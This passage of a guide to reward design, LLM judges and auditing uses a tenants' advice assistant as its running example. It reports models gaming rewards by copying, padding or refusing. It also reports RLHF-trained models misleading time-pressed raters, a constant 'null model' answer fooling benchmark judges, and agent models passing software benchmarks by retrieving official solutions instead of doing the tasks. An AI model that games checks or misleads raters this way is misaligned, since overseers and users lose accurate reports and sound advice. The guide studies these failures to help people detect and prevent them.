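where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 up to p = 0.5, about 0.49 at p = 0.7, 0.85 at p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 1. The training program then compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in all the answers sampled for that question. In the example, if the checker is certain about every sentence, the four good ones each have a credit of 1, the other two have 0, and the average is ⅔. Training makes the good sentences more likely in both answers and the copied and unsupported ones less likely.

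The team trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. A separate language model judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and the rate of unsupported sentences fell by a median of 38% across the twenty tests. Another checker, which had no role in training, found a median increase of 46% in the number of supported authored sentences. The trained models never copied, declined or padded noticeably more than the originals, and their answers never became much shorter. The three rival methods led to at least one of these shortcuts in 55 of their 60 tests. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B copied 29% of its words on ASQA, wrote 81 words per answer and kept an exact match of 44.9.

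Human annotators confirmed part of the improvement. Without knowing which model had written each sentence, they found 24.8% of the new Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences unsupported on one set of questions, down from 33.2% for the original. This is a reduction of about 25%, compared with the 38% reduction measured by the automatic judge on the same set.

The overall quality of the answers improved less clearly. Two LLM judges preferred the new answers to the original model's in 51% and 49% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. In a blind test on 75 pairs, annotators preferred the new answer 22 times and the old one 12 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Avoiding a decline is still an achievement, because the judges rated every rival method below the original model.

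Removing parts of the method shows why it needs several tests. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words on average instead of 22%. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on one unfamiliar set of questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When the team kept the same credits but added them up over whole answers, errors rose on four of the five sets.

The copy test only detects matching words, so a model could pass it by lightly rewording a source. Pham and colleagues checked for such near-copies and found fewer in the trained models' answers than in the original model's in 17 of the 20 tests. A more serious problem is that declining to answer never earns credit. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original had rightly declined because the passages didn't contain the answer. An LLM judge compared the new answers with the original refusals on 181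 such questions, and the new answers' win rate was only 32%.

Copying can also be what a reader needs. The exact wording of a statute may serve a tenant better than a small model's paraphrase. The support reward becomes harmful when it leads the model to copy the safest sentence and leave out the rest of the answer.

### Choosing a defence

Adding a term to the reward is the simplest remedy when the team can identify what is missing. With the relevance term used by Chen and colleagues, quality rose modestly instead of falling, though each answer required one extra judgement. But the weights need testing, as the effect of a larger λ showed, and every new term is another proxy. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO with and without the relevance term and found no measurable difference, though their runs were probably too short to reveal one.

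A penalty is easy to add and needs no new judge. A KL penalty is worth having because it gives the team more time to notice a problem. A penalty on one visible habit is riskier, because the model may replace that habit with another that the reward doesn't penalise. Before penalising copying, the team should check how the reward would score a refusal or an empty sentence.

For an assistant that writes from retrieved pages, sentence-level credit has the best evidence, including a check by human annotators. However, it requires a rule for recognising each shortcut in advance. The comparison also included only one training run of each rival method, so other teams need to repeat it.

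A team could also make the reward all-or-nothing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a language model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, filler can't compensate for an error. If an answer makes thirty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of passing, the whole answer passes only 21% of the time, so the model gains most by dropping its doubtful claims.

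With Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a reward based on VeriScore. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. The VeriScore version apparently had no relevance term, so this isn't a fair test of the full reward used by Xilun Chen's team. The all-or-nothing reward also gives the maximum reward to "I don't know" and to a fabrication that no retrieved document contradicts. It relies on the KL penalty to keep the model answering.

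Early stopping works with any of these rewards, because the team doesn't have to predict the shortcut in advance. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability. Such a rule needs frequent checks, because in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, models trained on the support reward alone were already giving shorter answers in the first quarter of the run. Early stopping can't fix a reward that makes answers worse from the start, but it limits the damage.

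The tenants' assistant retrieves pages before it answers, so copying from them is probably the first shortcut it would learn in training. Sentence-level credit would suit it, provided the team also rewards it for saying when the search has found nothing useful. Pham and colleagues suggest this reward but haven't tested it. The team would need to include questions that the pages can't answer in every checkpoint test, and stop training if the assistant starts answering them.

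## Choosing human and model judges

The housing team can stop training in time only if somebody, or some program, judges the answers at each checkpoint. That judge is a proxy too, and training pushes on everything its verdict depends on, including its mistakes. These are the main choices:

| Judge | Cost | Typical errors | Under optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | A few dollars per answer | Miss what they lack the time or knowledge to check | Wrong answers can become more convincing |
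| Experts | Highest | Disagree with each other, and skim when busy | The same risk if they are hurried |
| LLM judge with general instructions | Very low | Favours length and confidence | Answers drift towards the favoured style |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Low, plus the work of writing the rubric | Credits items that the answer only partly meets | Answers collect easy items and bury the important one |
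| Judge given the true outcome | Cheap to run, but outcomes can be expensive to obtain | Credits a right result reached by bad reasoning | Holds up best, where an outcome exists |

### Raters with three minutes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who judge the results.

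They used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. In the second task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. Judges in the first task earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, so rating 500 answers once would cost between $750 and $1,500.

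The team trained the question-answering model on two rewards, one from general votes on chatbot answers and the other from ratings of arguments about this kind of question.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

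Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the raters thought of. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The software also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics supplied the missing text and switched to a newer model, training on the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the new model but without the missing text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no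 longer fell as the reward rose.

In a statement printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in training software and that they had withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate people with no time to check it. The critics object that the original paper didn't mention this choice. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

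The measured changes in the raters' verdicts are still valid, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people. They do show what can happen when the judge can't see the evidence, as is the case in many evaluations. A rater who approves the tenants' assistant's answers without opening the links is in the same position as those reward models. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true outcome, correctness improved and the wrong answers fooled people far less often.

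### Judges that favour length

LLM judges have also rewarded form. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

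They corrected for this by modelling the judge. For each comparison, the probability of a win is

logistic(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ),

where θ is how good the model is relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting these numbers to the judge's verdicts, the software sets Δ to zero and averages the predicted wins. For example, if θ and the last term are zero and φ is 0.6, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 61% of the time, and the corrected figure is 50%.

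The length correction narrowed the GPT-4 version's range of scores to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. It worked less well for some other models. For an older GPT-4, it reduced the gap between the scores of concise and detailed answers only from 13.8 to 12.2 points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's corrected score still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to write, though some of that may be a real difference in quality.

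Correcting for length does not fix a judge's other weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with LLM judges. This was a deliberate attack, so the results provide little evidence about how these benchmarks rank models not designed to exploit the judge. They do show that a high win rate does not prove the answers were relevant.

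### The case for LLM judges

Newer model judges are much better than older ones, and for many jobs there is no realistic alternative. A team can't ask people to grade every answer in a training run, for example. People also disagree with each other more than one might expect. In a dataset described by Gehrmann, two people judging whether an article supported a summary agreed only 73% of the time.

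Mahmoud and colleagues compared the three leading models in their panel with medical and science experts, criterion by criterion. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. That is within the range that experts reach with one another on similar benchmarks. The team then compared cheaper judges with the panel's majority verdict on 2,000 prompts:

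| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The weaker judges mostly err by giving credit the panel would refuse. The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so each judge wrongly accepts a higher share of the *unmet* criteria.

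Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share mistakes. Gehrmann used several models to judge whether articles supported their summaries, and each matched the human label 70–74% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, two such judges would agree on about 60% of summaries, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%. Either they make many of the same mistakes or some of the human labels are wrong. Adding a second judge of this kind would not reveal either problem. An older model trained specifically for this task correlated better with the human labels (0.59) than the best general judge did (0.50).

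Strong judges can also disagree sharply about overall quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports blind comparisons of a small model's answers before and after training on a rubric. On science questions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the answers from before training in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1.2%, so a team using only one of these judges would have confidently reached a conclusion that the other contradicted.

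### Breaking quality into yes-or-no items

A rubric replaces "How good is this answer?" with a list of narrower items, such as "Does it state the notice period?" People can see which items an answer failed and argue about whether those items matter. A housing lawyer can write the items once, and the judge can apply them to thousands of answers. The score is usually the weighted share of items that the answer meets.

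Judges can still make mistakes on narrow questions. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge newly credited an item that all three panel models rejected, and had a language model sort them by cause. In 36.0%, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, an item might ask for the notice period and the date it starts from, and the judge would accept the period alone. In 34.6%, the judge accepted something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic.

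The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

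A judge may also accept an answer's claims about its own quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists this "self-certification" among judge biases, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a rubric judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. The latter's remedy is to make the judge quote the lines that satisfy each item, and then to check the quotations. This precaution takes little effort and suits any item that requires specific content.

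### Meeting the items without the quality

Even a perfect judge wouldn't solve the problem if the rubric left out what matters. In the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight was for things the answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Training with the strong judge raised the share of "contains" items that the medical model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the panel's preference for the original model when judging without the rubric, although overall quality declined less than half as much as with the weak judge.

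*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up item scores. Suppose the rubric for a tenant facing eviction has ten equally weighted items, five on whether the notice is valid and five on what to do next. The verdict on the notice and the deadline for responding are essential, and the other eight items are easy. An answer that meets only the eight easy items scores 80%. So does an answer that meets every item except two easy ones on what to do next.

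The proposed alternative gives credit for a group of items only if the answer meets all of them. The first answer then scores 0 and the second 50%. This also changes what training pays for. If the items are met independently, a small improvement in one of them raises the expected score in proportion to

(the group's share of the weight) × (the probability that the answer meets all the other items in the group).

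Suppose the model gives the right deadline 10% of the time and always meets the other four items in that group. Improving the deadline now raises the score five times as much as it did under the sum, and each easy item affects the score half as much as before.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with several scoring rules. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's rubrics, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores.

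| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the summed reward, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Shorter answers hardly helped. Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score also recovered about a third, and it is much less work to set up.

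This is good evidence that summing does harm in medicine, but none of the rewards brought the model back to where it started. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed omissions in the rubrics for the same kind of decline, and both explanations could be right. The results depend on the subject. Regrouping the original items helped little in science, while the summed reward improved appropriateness in writing tasks by 16 points. In medicine, fine-tuning on example answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and improved coverage about as much as the best reward did, but it lowered the model's score on a medical exam by almost 6 points.

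Before any training, the same team edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed score changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Anyone with a rubric and a judge can run this test in an afternoon. A rubric isn't ready to be used as a reward if deleting important content, such as the notice period, barely changes an answer's score.

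### Writing the rubric from known outcomes

Some tasks have a true outcome a computer can check, such as whether an airline booking went through. Checking it on a live system may be slow or risky, so a team might use past outcomes to teach a judge to recognise failure. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried this on records of AI agents handling customer requests. A language model repeatedly revised the judge's rubric after seeing the judge's mistakes alongside the true outcomes. The researchers then froze the rubric and tested it on new cases without giving the judge the outcomes.

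The paper focuses on the false-pass rate, the share of failed cases that the judge passes, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service. The judge passed 9 of 52 failed cases (0.173) with a generic rubric and 6 (0.115) with the new one. That is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as roughly half as often. In one of the three cases that account for the difference, the agent told the customer that the booking was successful after the booking system had rejected the payment. On a second benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

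The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, was also too weak to rely on. Its agreement with the true outcomes was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It passed only eight cases in the main test, six of which had actually failed. A judge that failed everything would have had a false-pass rate of zero and higher accuracy (83.9% against 77.4%), so the false-pass rate is of little use without the share of good cases rejected. Using known outcomes to improve a rubric is sensible, but it still needs testing with a competent judge and many more cases.

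### Choosing for a given task

A team should first look for parts of the task that have a known answer. The housing lawyer can write down the correct notice period for a hundred test questions. An LLM judge then only has to compare each answer with hers, which is much easier than knowing the law. The answer key needs updating when the law changes, and it can't cover new questions from tenants, so the team needs other judges for those.

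When a question has no answer key, what the judge can see matters more than whether the judge is a person. Whoever decides if a page supports a claim needs the page and enough time to read it. An LLM judge is a reasonable choice for this once the team has compared its verdicts with the lawyer's on the assistant's own answers, and a smaller model trained for the job may do better. Tenants should judge whether an explanation is clear, because their understanding is part of the goal, but they should not judge whether it is true.

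Most of the money for better judging should go to the judge that supplies a training reward, because the model is optimised against it most heavily. The held-out evaluator should come from a different developer than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. This happened on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

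If a strong judge is too expensive to use on everything, it can recheck only the items a cheap one has credited. In the science comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, over-crediting made up about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's disagreements with the panel, so rechecking credited items would catch most of them. The team can also use a sample of the lawyer's verdicts to correct its estimated error rate for the remaining mistakes. She should read some of the sampled answers without a rubric or a time limit, and begin by asking whether she would have given the tenant that advice.

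## Designing an audit that tests substance

The lawyer's reading helps the housing team decide when to stop training, but the charity that funds the service has to decide whether tenants can rely on the assistant. Its evidence comes from a team that has spent six months raising its own scores. The charity's auditor needs to examine the advice itself, because confirming only that the team has a checking procedure and follows it would be what Michael Power called a ritual of verification.

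### The procedure

Before anyone reads an answer, the charity and the lawyer should write down what the assistant is for, what counts as a failure, and the highest failure rate they will accept, such as 2% of answers. If they set this limit after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose one that the assistant meets. Because "accurate and helpful" is too vague for an answer to fail, they should define failure specifically enough for two lawyers to agree on it most of the time, for example as "a tenant who followed this answer would miss a deadline or give up a right".

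The auditor then draws a random sample of answers tenants have already received, so nobody can rewrite them or predict which ones the auditor will pick. The pool has to include refusals, error messages and very short replies, because a team that first removes "incomplete sessions" may be removing its worst answers, perhaps without realising it.

Reviewers then open each claim's source, copy out the sentence that supports the claim or note that there isn't one, and check the claim against current law. They don't see the automatic verdicts, because a reviewer who knows that a claim has passed may read the page looking for a way to agree. Copying the sentence takes a few seconds and lets somebody else check the reviewer's work. The sample needs both claims that the judge accepted and claims that it rejected, because reviewing only rejected claims can reveal false alarms but not missed errors.

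A held-out evaluator can mark far more answers than the lawyer can, perhaps all of them. The lawyer should read the answers on which the evaluator and the training judge disagree, since these often show new kinds of failure. But she must not add them to the random sample, because the extra suspicious answers would make the assistant look worse than it is.

Finally, the auditor publishes the score together with the figures that help explain it. Here is an invented comparison of two versions of the assistant:

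| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that their citations support | 71% | 88% |
| Average length in words | 160 | 240 |
| Claims per answer | 6 | 11 |
| Supported claims per answer that address the question | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Questions declined | 4% | 15% |

The support score rose by 17 points, but the number of useful claims per answer hardly changed, and more tenants got no answer. Tenants received about 384 useful supported claims per 100 questions in January and about 330 in June. An auditor who published only the first row would have reported a clear improvement.

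Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies from one trained model contained claims that were supported but didn't address the request. The model's precision score couldn't detect this problem.

### Tests that the right form can't pass

An auditor can find out whether the assistant uses its sources by changing them. On a private copy of the system, the auditor asks fifty questions with the usual pages, then with the key page removed, and then with that page restored but one detail changed. Each version needs several runs because answers vary even with the same sources, as Wallat and colleagues found when they tested reliance. If the changed detail appears in 35 of the 50 answers, and never when the page is unaltered, the other 15 answers probably came from the model's memory or another page, even if they cite the key page.

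The altered detail should be something that can't have been in the model's training data, such as an advice centre's new opening hours. If the auditor plants a false notice period, an assistant that ignores the page may give the tenant better advice than one that follows it. When the key page is missing, the assistant should say it can't find the answer, or cite another page that supports it. If it makes the same claim and links to whatever page is left, the team has found the June problem again.

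To test the checker, the auditor takes 200 claims that the lawyer has confirmed, changes a detail in half of them, shuffles all 200 and counts how many of the altered claims the checker rejects. *Veritas* (2026) describes a similar test of the official checks in DeepSWE, a set of software tasks. The researchers removed one piece from a correct solution to each task. In 36 of 106 tasks (34%), the check still gave the incomplete solution full marks.

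The same study tested MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. The judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, and in 47 it rejected a correct paraphrase. An auditor should therefore also submit some answers twice and reword some good ones. The reworded answers would also expose a checker that rejects everything.

A few dozen planted errors give only a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. Quinn and colleagues, for example, tested a generic judge on 52 failed cases, and its true false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The errors also need to resemble the assistant's own. Swapping "two months" for "two centuries" tests very little. It is better to plant variations of mistakes the lawyer has found in recent answers.

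Questions with no true answer test whether the assistant will invent one. The auditor might ask what a non-existent housing act says about pets. Confirming that the act doesn't exist takes some work. After searching databases for similar titles, Naboulsi used a language model to reject invented titles that were too close in meaning to a real work. This second check caught all 30 pairs of near-duplicates he tested it on. It also rejected three of six pairs that were related but different, so he lost some usable questions, but a real work was less likely to slip through. The auditor should mix these questions with ordinary ones, because otherwise an assistant that declines everything would get a perfect result.

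The easiest test is to submit answers that don't address the question: a blank page, a polite paragraph that fits any question, and a well-cited answer to a different question. If any of these scores close to a real answer, the auditor should repair the scoring before using it. This test is worth an hour's work because a null model, which gives the same response to every prompt, received high scores from AlpacaEval's judge.

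The most direct test is to measure whether people do the task better with the answer. The auditor could give tenants a realistic letter from a landlord and ask what they would do and by when. A random half would get the assistant's answer, and the rest would get the government's guidance page. The lawyer would mark their decisions against a key she had written in advance, since tenants may be very satisfied with a wrong answer. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other decide correctly, each group needs about 170 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A test of that size is too expensive to run every month, but the charity could run it once a year.

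### How many answers to check

Suppose the lawyer checks n independent answers and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 answers the bound is 1%, and with the fifty answers she can read in a month it is about 6%. Fifty clean answers therefore can't show that the assistant meets a 2% limit. She would need about 150. A single failure among 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

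These figures assume she recognises every failure. If she notices only four out of five, a clean result from 300 answers gives a bound of 1.25%. The result also applies only to the version of the assistant and the period she sampled.

Claims within one answer are not independent. If the assistant finds the wrong page, several of its claims will probably be wrong together. A common approximation for the number of independent claims is

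n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between errors in the same answer. Take 300 claims from 30 answers, ten from each, with r = 0.3. They count as about 81 independent claims, so the bound rises from 1% to 3.7%. If the claims in an answer are always all right or all wrong, the lawyer has effectively checked 30 things, and the bound is about 10%.

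She would learn more by checking one claim from each of 300 answers. She can estimate the share of bad claims by choosing each one at random. If she instead chooses the claim the tenant is most likely to act on, she learns how often the assistant gets the main point wrong, which is closer to what the charity wants to know.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The held-out evaluator can check thousands of claims, but its pass rate isn't the share of good claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let θ be the true share of good claims, a the share of good claims that the judge accepts, and r the share of bad claims that it rejects. The judge passes some good claims and some bad ones, so its pass rate is

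p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − r).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − r) + θ(a + r − 1), and therefore

θ = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 96% of the assistant's claims. When the lawyer last tested the judge, before the team optimised the assistant, it accepted 97% of good claims and rejected 60% of bad ones. With those rates, the estimated share of good claims is (0.96 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.97 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.56/0.57, or about 98%. This is slightly higher than the pass rate because the judge wrongly rejects more claims than it wrongly accepts.

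Now suppose that optimisation has taught the assistant to make the kinds of mistake that the judge overlooks, so that the judge rejects only 10% of bad claims. The estimate becomes 0.06/0.07, or 86% good. For 1,000 claims, the two cases look like this:

| | Judge rejects 60% of bad claims | Judge rejects 10% of bad claims |
|---|---|---|
| Good claims | 982 | 857 |
| Good claims that pass | 953 | 831 |
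| Bad claims that pass | 7 | 129 |
| All claims that pass | 960 | 960 |

The pass rate is the same in both cases, but eighteen times as many bad claims reach tenants in the second. Nobody could tell the two cases apart without labelling some of the new claims. Auditors must therefore measure the judge's error rates again on the optimised outputs.

Lee and colleagues prove that their correction still works when the proportion of good answers changes, provided the judge's error rates for good and bad answers stay the same. Optimising against a judge tends to break this condition, because it removes the errors that the judge catches and leaves, or adds, those it misses.

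The condition can fail even without optimisation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the same judges on answers from two small models. He measured a + r − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the two models' values were similar on mathematics questions (0.64 and 0.67) but far apart on biology questions (0.18 and 0.53). In biology, applying one model's error rates to both could lead an evaluator to conclude confidently that the better model was worse.

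An auditor can test whether an old correction still applies by having experts label a small sample from each new version. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a correction to one system and tried it on four others. It worked for three, but the corrected scores were far too high for the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful. The labelled sample exposed the error. When a correction fails this way, they advise making a new one or publishing no estimate.

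The formula also becomes very imprecise when the judge is weak, because its denominator, a + r − 1, is then small. If the lawyer measures the judge's error rates on 100 good claims and 100 bad ones, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the 98% estimate and about 22 points for the 86% estimate. If 86% of claims are good, she would have to check roughly 700 at random to find 100 bad ones. Her own verdicts on those 700 would give the share of good claims with a standard error of 1.3 points, so she should use them and ignore the judge's.

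The correction doesn't need many labelled examples if the judge is reasonably accurate. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 examples, half good and half bad, give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide for a judge that accepts 90% of good answers, rejects 70% of bad ones and passes 30% of answers overall. They suggest starting with about ten of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

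### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Good methods don't help much if the auditor would rather not find problems. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since an auditor who filed a false report could lose their licence and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

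The researchers assigned about half of 473 plants at random to a different system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% figure, but the visits were unannounced.
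- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the repeat readings showed that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

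The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors can't explain the whole effect, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

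The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, repeat readings give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins customers. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The housing charity could copy the arrangement fairly easily by keeping a list of law clinics, assigning one at random, paying it a fixed fee and having another clinic repeat a fifth of its reviews. Linking pay to agreement would be riskier than it was in Gujarat, because two honest lawyers can disagree about whether an answer is misleading. A clinic paid to match another's verdicts might start guessing what the other would say.

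### Passes that didn't survive a second look

A model can pass a check without doing the work even when the checker is a program with no customers to please. The best recent evidence comes from agent benchmarks, which give a model a task with many steps, such as repairing software, and check the result automatically. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built automated attacks on ten of these benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine without completing any of the tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that AI models given only the task description could pass 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) without doing the work.

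Those studies tested deliberate cheating, so they measure the opportunity to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) re-examined 3,810 passing runs in which nobody had asked the models to cheat. On SWEBench Pro, a set of software tasks, they judged that Anthropic's Fable 5 had exploited the test in at least one passing run on 73% of the 49 tasks compared. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 68% of 104 tasks. In many of these runs, the model had found the official solution in the project's saved history.

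The next models cheated much less, at rates of 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Luo and colleagues didn't give all the models the same access to the internet or to the saved history, so some may have had fewer chances to cheat. The rates also count only tasks that a model passed, so a task may drop out of the count if a model stops cheating on it and fails. This effect explains little of the improvement, because the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Anthropic models passed.

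These percentages show that passing results are worth checking again, and that one model's rate is a poor predictor of the next model's. They don't apply to housing advice, where the assistant has no official solution to copy.

### Cost, disagreement and drift

Reading 300 answers at half an hour each takes 150 hours, or six months at the lawyer's usual pace. She can cut this to 50 hours by checking only the claim that the tenant would act on, which takes ten minutes per answer. Combining a model judge with a small labelled sample can save more. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, labelling 5% of the answers was enough to rank pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. But their "expert" labels came from GPT-5, so the result shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, and a team would need to repeat the test with human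 experts.

A very low price is a warning that an audit may not be thorough. Factories in Gujarat paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. A charity that receives a quote to review 300 legal answers in an afternoon should expect the reviewer to skip some of the checks too.

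Experts also disagree, which limits how precise any audit can be. Two researchers on Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or not and agreed on 34 of them (87%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, because most runs fell into the same category and labellers would often have agreed by chance. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other. With three categories, the two researchers agreed on 31 runs, and the automatic judges matched them on all 31. That result overstates the judges' accuracy because it leaves out the difficult runs, on which the researchers disagreed.

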